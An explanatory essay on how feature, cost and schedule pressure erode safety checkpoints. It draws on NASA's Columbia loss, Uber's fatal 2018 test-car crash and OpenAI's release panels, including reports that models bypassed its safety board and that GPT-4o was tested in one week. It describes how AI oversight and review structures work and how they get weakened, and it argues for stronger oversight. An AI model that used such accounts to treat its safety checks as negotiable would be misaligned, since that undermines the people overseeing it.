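# Safety review panels and the protection of AI safety checks from commercial pressure

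## Safety checkpoints, review panels and the pressures on them

In AI development, a safety checkpoint is a test, monitor, restriction or sign-off that a system must pass or run under before work on it continues. AI companies set up checkpoints because their models can do harm the companies did not intend, such as giving false medical information or helping an attacker break into a computer network. The decision to train, use or release a model is based on a safety review, in which a review panel examines the evidence about the model's dangers and safeguards. The panel then either recommends a decision or makes it.

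Safety checkpoints cost money, take time and often make a product less pleasant to use, so someone in the company nearly always has a decent reason to want one relaxed. Other industries have faced this problem for far longer, and much of the thinking about it comes from investigators of ferry disasters and space shuttle losses.

### One model, from training to release

A hypothetical company is building a model called Heron. Before training begins, a safety team estimates what Heron will be able to do and what precautions it will need, and the company's leaders approve the run. During training, engineers test intermediate copies for dangerous abilities, such as writing code that breaks into other computers. The head of research reads the results and decides whether to continue.

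Then the company's staff start using Heron, mostly to write software. Outsiders tend to forget this stage because there is no launch and no customer. But Heron can now reach the company's files and machines, and a model can do harm there without going on sale. For that reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors examine internal use and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as finished products. At Heron's company, the security team limits what the model can touch and monitors what it does, and the head of research signs off again.

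The heaviest review comes at release. Testers try to make Heron misbehave, engineers add filters against the worst requests, and a review panel reads the results and sends a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides whether to release the model. Monitoring continues after launch. The model should go through at least some of the tests again after each update because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a conclusion about an AI system can go out of date within days or weeks.

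Real companies differ in the details, but two features of Heron's path are worth looking for at any company. First, the head of research, who signs off on training and internal use, also has to deliver the model on time. Second, the panel has no blocking authority, so it can advise against a release but can't stop it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that makes recommendations to the company's leadership, is also advisory. Advice can be enough when the person at the top wants to hear it, but when that person badly wants to launch, a panel needs blocking authority to prevent the release.

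### Three pressures

Feature pressure is the push to weaken a checkpoint because it limits what the product can do or makes users like it less. Suppose one of Heron's filters refuses questions about drug doses. Nurses complain, with some justification, and a product manager asks the safety team to loosen the filter. The team cannot tell a nurse from a teenager planning an overdose, so any loosening would apply to both.

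Cost pressure is pressure to weaken a checkpoint because it uses money, staff, computing power or time. For example, a second model reads all of Heron's conversations and flags the alarming ones. This uses a noticeable share of the company's computing power, so the finance department suggests having the model read only one conversation in ten.

Demonstration pressure is the push to weaken a checkpoint so that a system is ready by a fixed date, such as a launch or demo, or looks good on the day. For example, Heron's testers want eight more days, but the company has booked a stage for Thursday, and the project lead proposes to finish the tests after the event.

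The cumulative effect of these requests is hard to prevent because each one would sound sensible in a meeting, and nobody in these examples wants an unsafe product.

### How checkpoints erode

Erosion is the gradual loss of safety checkpoints through decisions that each seem reasonable when made. For example, Uber removed safety layers from its self-driving test cars before a fatal crash in 2018. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives an influential account of how erosion happens, drawing on several decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory into industrial accidents.

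Jens Rasmussen pictured people at work as moving around in a space with three edges. Beyond the first the business fails financially, beyond the second staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. Inside the space, people use their considerable freedom to try shortcuts and adjust to local conditions. Rasmussen likened these small variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers keep pushing for efficiency, and people left to themselves find the way of working that takes least effort. Both pressures move work away from the first two edges and towards the edge of safety. A safety campaign can push the other way, but Rasmussen thought it works only while somebody keeps pushing.

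Layers of defence make the drift harder to see. Engineers give a dangerous plant several protections so that the failure of one will not cause an accident, so nothing visible happens when somebody weakens one of them. That person also cannot work out how much safety is left, because it depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each been saving time or money within their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect.

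A period without accidents offers little reassurance, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten seriously dangerous requests reach Heron each year and must pass four checkpoints, each of which independently misses one in ten. One dangerous request in ten thousand would get past all four, so the company should expect an accident about once in a thousand years.

| Checkpoints left | Expected accidents | Chance of six months without one |
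|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 years | 99.95% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 years | 99.5% |
| 2 | 1 in 10 years | 95% |
| 1 | 1 a year | 61% |

Managers who remove a checkpoint, wait six months and then look for damage will probably find none, even after the third removal, when the risk is a thousand times what it was. Each quiet half-year then becomes an argument for the next cut. (Real checkpoints often share the same blind spots, so the starting figure flatters them.)

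Rasmussen offered a diagram and no measurements. The disasters he cited, among them Bhopal and Chernobyl, are by definition cases in which nobody stopped the drift, so we cannot use them to estimate how often organisations drift towards an accident and recover. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later computer simulation, reproduced the behaviour he described, but this is mild support at best because the simulation starts from his assumptions. The claim about layered defences seems stronger to me than the rest would suggest, because it needs hardly any psychology beyond the fact that people cannot react to a loss that has no visible effect.

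Rasmussen's picture does not explain why people near the edge, who are often careful and competent, fail to notice where they are. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, argued that their sense of what is normal shifts with their practice. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) applied the idea to the loss of a second shuttle.

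Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to come loose. When it first did, engineers examined the damage and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and flights continued. After that, they took each new strike as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and repairs to the heat-resistant tiles became routine maintenance. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the booster rockets. Managers gave the event a lower classification than any earlier loss of foam from the same part of the tank. They set a deadline for dealing with it that fell after the next launch, and later moved that deadline to after Columbia's flight.

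The uneventful flights between foam strikes looked like evidence that it was safe to keep flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that "taken one at a time, each decision seemed correct." It found the same pattern behind the Challenger accident, where engineers had grown used to hot gas eroding the rubber seals in the boosters.

### Schedule and money at NASA

NASA's deadline for launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, is a nearly pure example of demonstration pressure. Headquarters wanted to launch on 19 February 2004, which was realistic when managers approved the date in 2001. Technical problems then used up the spare days. Managers recovered some by planning work over holidays, hiring a third shift and reducing the scope of some tests, but by December 2002 they had none left. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.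 One employee told the Board that NASA needed to impress Congress with its control of the budget, though the date seemed arbitrary to many staff.

The Board formally found only that the countdown "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions. The evidence from the flight itself is more direct. While Columbia was in orbit, shuttle managers worried about how the foam strike would affect the launch schedule. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked about the earlier argument for flying despite foam loss because she needed one for the next flight. She called that argument "lousy", although she had been in the meeting that accepted it and had not objected.

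Cost pressure had begun earlier. NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, as Warwick reported from the Board's findings. Shuttle managers also "bought" safety services from NASA's regional centres, so the people meant to oversee the programme depended on it for funding. In one case, an official who advised the programme on safety also ran a supposedly independent assessment of that work.

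As a result, safety staff said little during Columbia's last flight. Engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the damaged wing, but senior managers did not pursue them. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have proved it. The Board thought NASA had the burden of proof backwards, because the people running such a dangerous operation should have to show that it is safe. Any review panel must also choose what happens when evidence is missing.

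### A reviewer with no stake in the schedule

The reviewers needed expertise as well as independence. The engineers who estimated the damage used a computer model called Crater on a piece of foam 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Boeing had more experienced Crater users in another office, but nobody asked them. A reviewer is independent if their budget and career do not depend on the answer, and expert if they know enough to recognise a wrong one. An outsider with no stake in the launch could have missed the problem in the Crater presentation, and an expert on the shuttle programme's payroll could have spotted it and kept quiet. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for both qualities in AI auditors.

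The Board's main organisational remedy was recommendation 7.5-1, an independent Technical Engineering Authority. The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. This power mattered because NASA had listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had issued waivers for 3,233 of them. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte in Warwick's report.

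Earlier inquiries, including the one into Challenger, had already urged NASA to make its safety staff more independent. The Board added an idea from the US Navy, that independent safety staff should control the requirements themselves. NASA's safety office mostly watched others apply them. The Navy's reactor programme works this way and had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. This suggests that independent checks help, though military and commercial launches also differ in other ways.

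NASA acted on the recommendation by setting up an Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests and analyses, and by creating an Independent Technical Authority. The Return to Flight Task Group, which checked the agency's response, concluded in a statement carried by SpaceRef that NASA had met the intent of the Board's recommendations on management. Seven of the group's members were uneasy about that verdict. In *Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues warned that judging the recommendations one at a time could leave a misleading impression of accomplishment. The Board had made the same complaint about NASA's decisions on foam.

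The technical authority's separate funding, at least, was still in place after fifteen years at NASA, an agency that had undone many of its post-Challenger reforms. In NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), an internal decision memo, senior managers chose to keep both the authority's structure and its independent funding. This is evidence that an organisation can maintain such an arrangement, but it is little help in judging how often the authority has stopped anything.

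### Four protections and how they work

AI companies have four main ways of keeping checkpoints in place, and each counters a different part of the process that Rasmussen and Vaughan described.

A safety review before release lets one group examine the scattered decisions together while stopping is still possible. It works best when the company has written down the threshold for passing beforehand. Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy for drift was to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people near it, and a written threshold does that. A review can also become a formality. NASA required every responsible party to sign before a launch, and the Board concluded that with so many signatures nobody was really accountable.

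Panels that include domain experts rely on them to recognize harm. These experts know fields such as medicine, child safety or biology, rather than how to build the system. A psychiatrist may see danger in a conversation that an engineer would score as friendly and helpful. But the experts have to see the relevant evidence, and someone with power has to listen to them.

Written incident reviews record what went wrong, why the checkpoints missed it and what will change. They counter normalisation because a later reader can compare the tenth incident with the first and with the original standard. That comparison depends on recording minor incidents too. NASA's problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had formally declared anomalies, so anyone who looked there for the trend could not see it.

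A fixed safety cost is safety spending set by a requirement, so a project's manager may not cut it to meet a budget or schedule. At NASA, a programme's funding affected how much safety work it could buy. The Navy's submarine safety programme was relatively well protected from budget pressure, and its managers could not change a safety requirement without approval from the separate organisation that owned it.

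## Uber's self-driving test programme before the 2018 fatal crash

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had no independent safety authority like the ones in the US Navy. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the unit's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

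The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's data, video of the operator and Uber's records.

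### The last six seconds

Uber's software predicted an object's path by classifying it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then combining the usual behaviour of that category with the object's recent movements. Two design choices caused this method to fail in Tempe. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the record of the object's earlier movements. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

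| Seconds before impact | What Uber's software did | What else might have acted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and labelled her a vehicle | The car was on a bend, so even an attentive driver might have missed her |
| 5.2 to 4.2 | Changed the label to "other", then to vehicle, and predicted no movement | Uber's later software would have recognised a pedestrian at 4.5 and soon braked |
| 3.9 | Predicted a vehicle moving along the next lane | The road straightened, and an attentive driver could have seen her 74 metres ahead |
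| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and "other" | An attentive driver still had time to stop |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Changed the label to bicycle, moving along the next lane | Volvo's collision warning would have sounded at 2.5 |
| 1.5 | Changed the label to "other" and planned to steer around her | Volvo's automatic braking would have started at 1.4 |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and held off braking for one second | Without this delay, the software could have started to brake |
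| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | The operator had looked up less than a second earlier |
| 0.02 | Handed over control as the operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph | Nothing |

The one-second delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking (more than 7 metres per second squared) or braking that built up very quickly. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after the delay, the software did not use it to reduce the force of the impact.

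Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision, because the car was only about 22 metres from impact when the delay began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking, within the software's limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 30 mph. Uber later let the brakes build up force four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Recognising the pedestrian earlier, or using Volvo's own braking system, would have helped far more.

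### What happened to each layer

The car's Volvo collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. The two companies told investigators that Volvo's systems were incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

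Uber solved the compatibility problem before it resumed testing nine months after the crash, by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority. The obstacle was therefore mostly engineering time, so cost pressure is the best explanation for why Uber had not fixed the problem earlier, though the NTSB did not record anyone weighing that expense.

The delay before hard braking is a case of feature pressure. Uber said it wanted to stop false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The delay also had a safety rationale, because needless hard braking could cause more rear-end crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times between September 2016 and March 2018, though investigators did not say that sudden braking had caused those crashes. But the delay left the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

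Uber then cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, the best-documented example of cost pressure in the programme. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Less than five months before the crash, Uber moved the recording task to a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. General Motors' self-driving affiliate Cruise used two people per car at the time (Fortune, 2019).

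A second operator might have been looking at the laptop when Herzberg appeared, and so might not have given a warning in time. But a colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for the operator at the wheel to watch television.

Uber could also have caught the phone use on video, because every test car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The penalty was supposed to be dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, which Uber judged on professionalism, collaboration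 and initiative, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Nobody recorded why checks were so rare. One plausible guess is cost pressure, because watching video takes staff time.

Uber's self-driving unit had a technical team for system safety but had never set up a division for the safety of its road tests, so commercial pressure could not have removed one. It also had no formal safety plan, and no federal rule required one. According to techyes (2019), Uber said its policies and engineering practices together could count as a plan.

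A safety division might have noticed how the other decisions combined. Engineers had delayed the car's braking on the assumption that an attentive person would step in, while the company cut the number of people in the car from two to one and seldom checked whether that person was attentive. Each change had a respectable reason, which is how safety checks usually erode. Only the head of operations was responsible for assessing the changes together, and that person also had to run the testing programme.

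### The chief executive's ride

The evidence of pressure to put on a good demonstration is weaker. Matousek and Bort reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that Uber had turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The team was preparing to take him on a ride originally planned for around April 2018. Matousek and Bort relied on unnamed employees and on documents they had viewed.

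Brad Templeton's commentary on 4brad, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, discussed a reported order to make the ride smoother for this demonstration, with no more than one incident per demo, such as braking for something that wasn't there. Templeton explained that engineers can make a ride smoother simply by having the car brake for fewer things.

Official findings confirm that Volvo's automatic braking was off and that Uber's software delayed hard braking. The NTSB's final report does not mention the ride. According to its preliminary report, as quoted by Auto Rental News, automatic braking was disabled to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." That purpose is consistent with both an engineer's concern about rear-end crashes and a manager's concern about the chief executive's comfort.

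The planned ride is a poor explanation for switching off Volvo's system, because both companies confirmed a technical reason. It could more easily explain why Uber introduced a delay in the software's braking, but the final report does not date that decision, so it does not establish whether plans for the ride came first. The allegation of pressure from demonstrations at Uber is credible and comes from people who may have been in a position to know, but no official finding supports it.

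### Whether the operator's inattention explains the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by failing to assess safety risks adequately, oversee operators effectively, or take adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people supervising a reliable machine to stop paying attention. It attributed all three failures to the unit's "inadequate safety culture". It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

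There is a serious case for blaming the operator. She had completed Uber's training, the company banned phone use at the wheel, and posters near the operators' lounge repeated the ban. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

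But her inattention only partly explains the crash, because safety layers were also missing. Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the crash or greatly reduced the impact, even while she was looking at her phone. Uber also had good reason to expect inattention, since it had already caught 18 operators on their phones. Research cited in the report found that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare, so operators become less reliable as the car improves. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated the difficulty of the operators' task, according to Streetsblog California (2019).

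The objection draws more support from the label "probable cause" than from the evidence. Visual Expert, a human factors website, argued that the NTSB uses "probable cause" and "contributing factor" as technical terms that imply blame, and that it distinguishes between them inconsistently. The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame. Bruce Landsberg, its vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. He thought Uber's managers had also become complacent, because they had dropped the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well.

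Investigators also based their findings about safety culture on evidence unrelated to the operator's phone. Uber's policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after accidents, but the company applied it sporadically. Nobody hired after May 2017 took a pre-employment test, including this operator, who joined that June. She did not take a drug test after the fatal crash either, although her supervisor came to the scene. Investigators found no sign that she was impaired, but they treated the missed tests as evidence that Uber did not enforce its own safety rules. The unit also had no fatigue policy beyond a memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home.

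### What Uber changed before testing resumed

Uber stopped all its public-road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. The company then carried out an internal assessment and commissioned an outside review. It had restored or added every layer described above by the time it resumed testing on 20 December 2018.

Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on. Uber's software no longer delayed emergency braking, and it could brake hard to reduce the force of a collision it could not prevent. It also kept an object's movement history when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber, whose car was under investigation, ran its own simulation of the Tempe crash with a September 2018 version of the software and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the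 original impact. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some of the technical and operational changes before the crash.

Two people again sat in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It set up a separate safety department under someone with long experience in safety management, and made the operational safety and training teams independent of the teams developing and testing the car. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern, though this did not give them the authority to stop it.

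Along with these changes, Uber made its test programme much smaller, resuming on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. Uber said removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but it had shown this only at the lower speed. Feature pressure would return on faster roads, where needless hard braking is more dangerous. The NTSB said the reforms "begin to address" the deficiencies, and recommended that Uber finish building a formal safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. In August 2020 Uber also promised to publish more safety information about its cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

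All of this was voluntary for Uber. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* lists limited public oversight among the failures behind the crash. Investigators recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention, and that the state have a group of experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit. When the investigators reported in November 2019, another company could still test in Arizona as Uber had on the night of the crash.

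## OpenAI's release panels and the GPT-4o launch, 2022–2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also set up its safety reviews without a law that required them. Its first release panel was the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft, its multi-billion-dollar partner. According to Microsoft's response to the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. A model that reached one of those levels was supposed to go to the board before its first release or a later deployment. Microsoft cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through this process.

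A joint panel has some formal independence, since OpenAI's chief executive cannot dismiss Microsoft's staff, but both companies wanted to sell products built on the models. Information about how the board worked in practice comes mostly from former OpenAI insiders and concerns two models, GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4 Turbo.

### GPT-4 in India and the review of GPT-4 Turbo

In winter 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one of them. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Both claims appear in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter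 Keach Hagey, who drew on insider accounts.

The India test came up again in 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, went to trial. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that GPT-4 went into use in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, and that she was concerned about the precedent this set. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* described the test as one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

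Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 does not contradict any of this, because the review could have come after the test. More than one insider has made the India claim, once under oath, so it is probably true. It is harder to judge how much the test mattered, because a small trial of a model can be harmless even when nobody has approved it.

The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is more complicated. In a recorded deposition for the same trial, Mira Murati said that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026).

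Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. When Molo put this to an expert on nonprofit governance, the expert replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, but he was giving an opinion on facts he had to assume. Murati's testimony suggests that Altman misled her about whether a model needed a review, but it does not establish that the model was released without one.

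These witnesses testified in a case involving a lot of money and ill will. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Murati accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* noted that Musk could gain from limiting a competitor's commercial ambitions. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The suit was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, so the verdict did not settle what happened at the Deployment Safety Board.

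If the insiders are right, Microsoft ran a test without asking the panel, and Altman misstated to others what the panel had approved or needed to see. Nobody overruled the panel, so the authority to block a release does not help in either situation. Somebody has to make sure that models reach the panel, and the directors need to hear its verdicts from someone other than the chief executive. Toner made a broader complaint on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes and that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without warning them (Fortune, 2024).

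### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

The directors fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. The following month, OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. OpenAI also created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) but did not explain how the group related to the joint board with Microsoft.

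Under the 2023 version, a Preparedness team tested models and scored their risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. The team sent a monthly report to the SAG, the company's leaders and the directors. The SAG assessed each case, and its chair forwarded it to the leaders with suggested next steps. The chief executive or their delegate then decided.

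The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept this decision-making chain but changed the paperwork. Staff now write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. OpenAI did not specify which team writes them.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the directors | Leadership |
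| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate |
| What the directors receive | Documents, without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and reports they ask for |
| Who can reverse the decision | The directors | The directors |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside testers, where OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are available |
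| Safety drills | At least one a year recommended | No longer a priority |

Most of the changes are small, and nearly all of them reduce what people outside the leadership can see or do. OpenAI also dropped the drills, which it had wanted in 2023 partly to test how its emergency responses would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". In 2025 it said it was moving to continuous attempts to break its safeguards, which is a good way to find technical weaknesses but does not test how managers behave when a launch is at stake.

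Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI calls this "High" capability and, under its 2025 procedure, requires safeguards before release. Staff send the SAG a Capabilities Report, and the SAG agrees that the model has crossed the threshold. The Safeguards Report then describes a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a monitor that looks for users who get past it.

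The SAG can now recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. In this example, it finds that the monitor misses too much and recommends giving the model only to vetted laboratories. The chief executive can still release the model to everyone, because "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations."

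Both versions specify, "for the avoidance of doubt", that leaders can make decisions without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI also asked the SAG to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the risk. In 2023, OpenAI had described a pause as the last resort, but one that might be necessary.

The SAG can make some decisions itself. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of severe harm could happen, and it makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. In principle, that second power addresses disputes like the one over GPT-4 Turbo. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, so a chief executive who rejected the recommendation would have trouble hiding that from staff.

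The board of directors, which oversees the chief executive, has a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, and Altman was one of its first members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. By September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair.

OpenAI has described the committee's powers in two ways. In February 2025, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* gave it "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Two months later, the revised framework let the committee review decisions and demand reports, but gave the full board the power to reverse a decision and did not mention delay. The two descriptions are compatible, but they differ in practice because a delay happens before the public has the model and a reversal may happen afterwards. Neither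 document gave an example of the committee using its power.

The 2025 framework does not name the SAG's members, so an outsider would also struggle to judge whether they are independent or expert. A freelance journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the group in April 2025. A spokesperson identified the chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years and led the group for two months. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had spread the Preparedness team's work across several teams. A former employee told the journalist that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

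### If a rival releases first

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. The reasoning is that OpenAI's restraint prevents less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. That is sometimes true, for example when anyone can already get detailed help with a cyberattack from a rival's model. Refusing to give the same help then mostly inconveniences honest customers.

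OpenAI said it would make the change only after rigorously confirming that the rival had released such a system and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), repeats these conditions.

The announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders can check it. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent that, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether it has been met, and they would be deciding just after a competitor had taken the lead. A team that wanted to relax a checkpoint could therefore make a plausible case for doing so.

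### One week to test GPT-4o

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a version of GPT-4 that could also handle sound and images. It was the company's first big chance to apply the framework. That July, the Washington Post reported how the tests had gone, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal. The article relied on three people familiar with the matter, an unnamed representative of the Preparedness team, and an on-the-record company statement.

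According to the three people, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet it. The company invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. One of the three objected that nobody yet knew whether the model was safe to release, and said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

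The Preparedness representative confirmed the single week and admitted that the timing had been "squeezed", but said the team had completed the tests. He said he had seen in April that time would be short, and had agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier iteration of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

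Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been hard on its staff. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one week* supports at least part of her account, reporting that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4o's voice function until the autumn because safety tests were still under way.

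Critics and the company both say that the tests took a week and that this was too tight, but they disagree about whether that counts as a failure. Other articles, such as the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch deadline* (2024), retold the Post's report without adding witnesses, so the account still depends on a handful of unnamed people. One of them, who was defending the tests, confirmed the most important fact, which is the tight one-week schedule.

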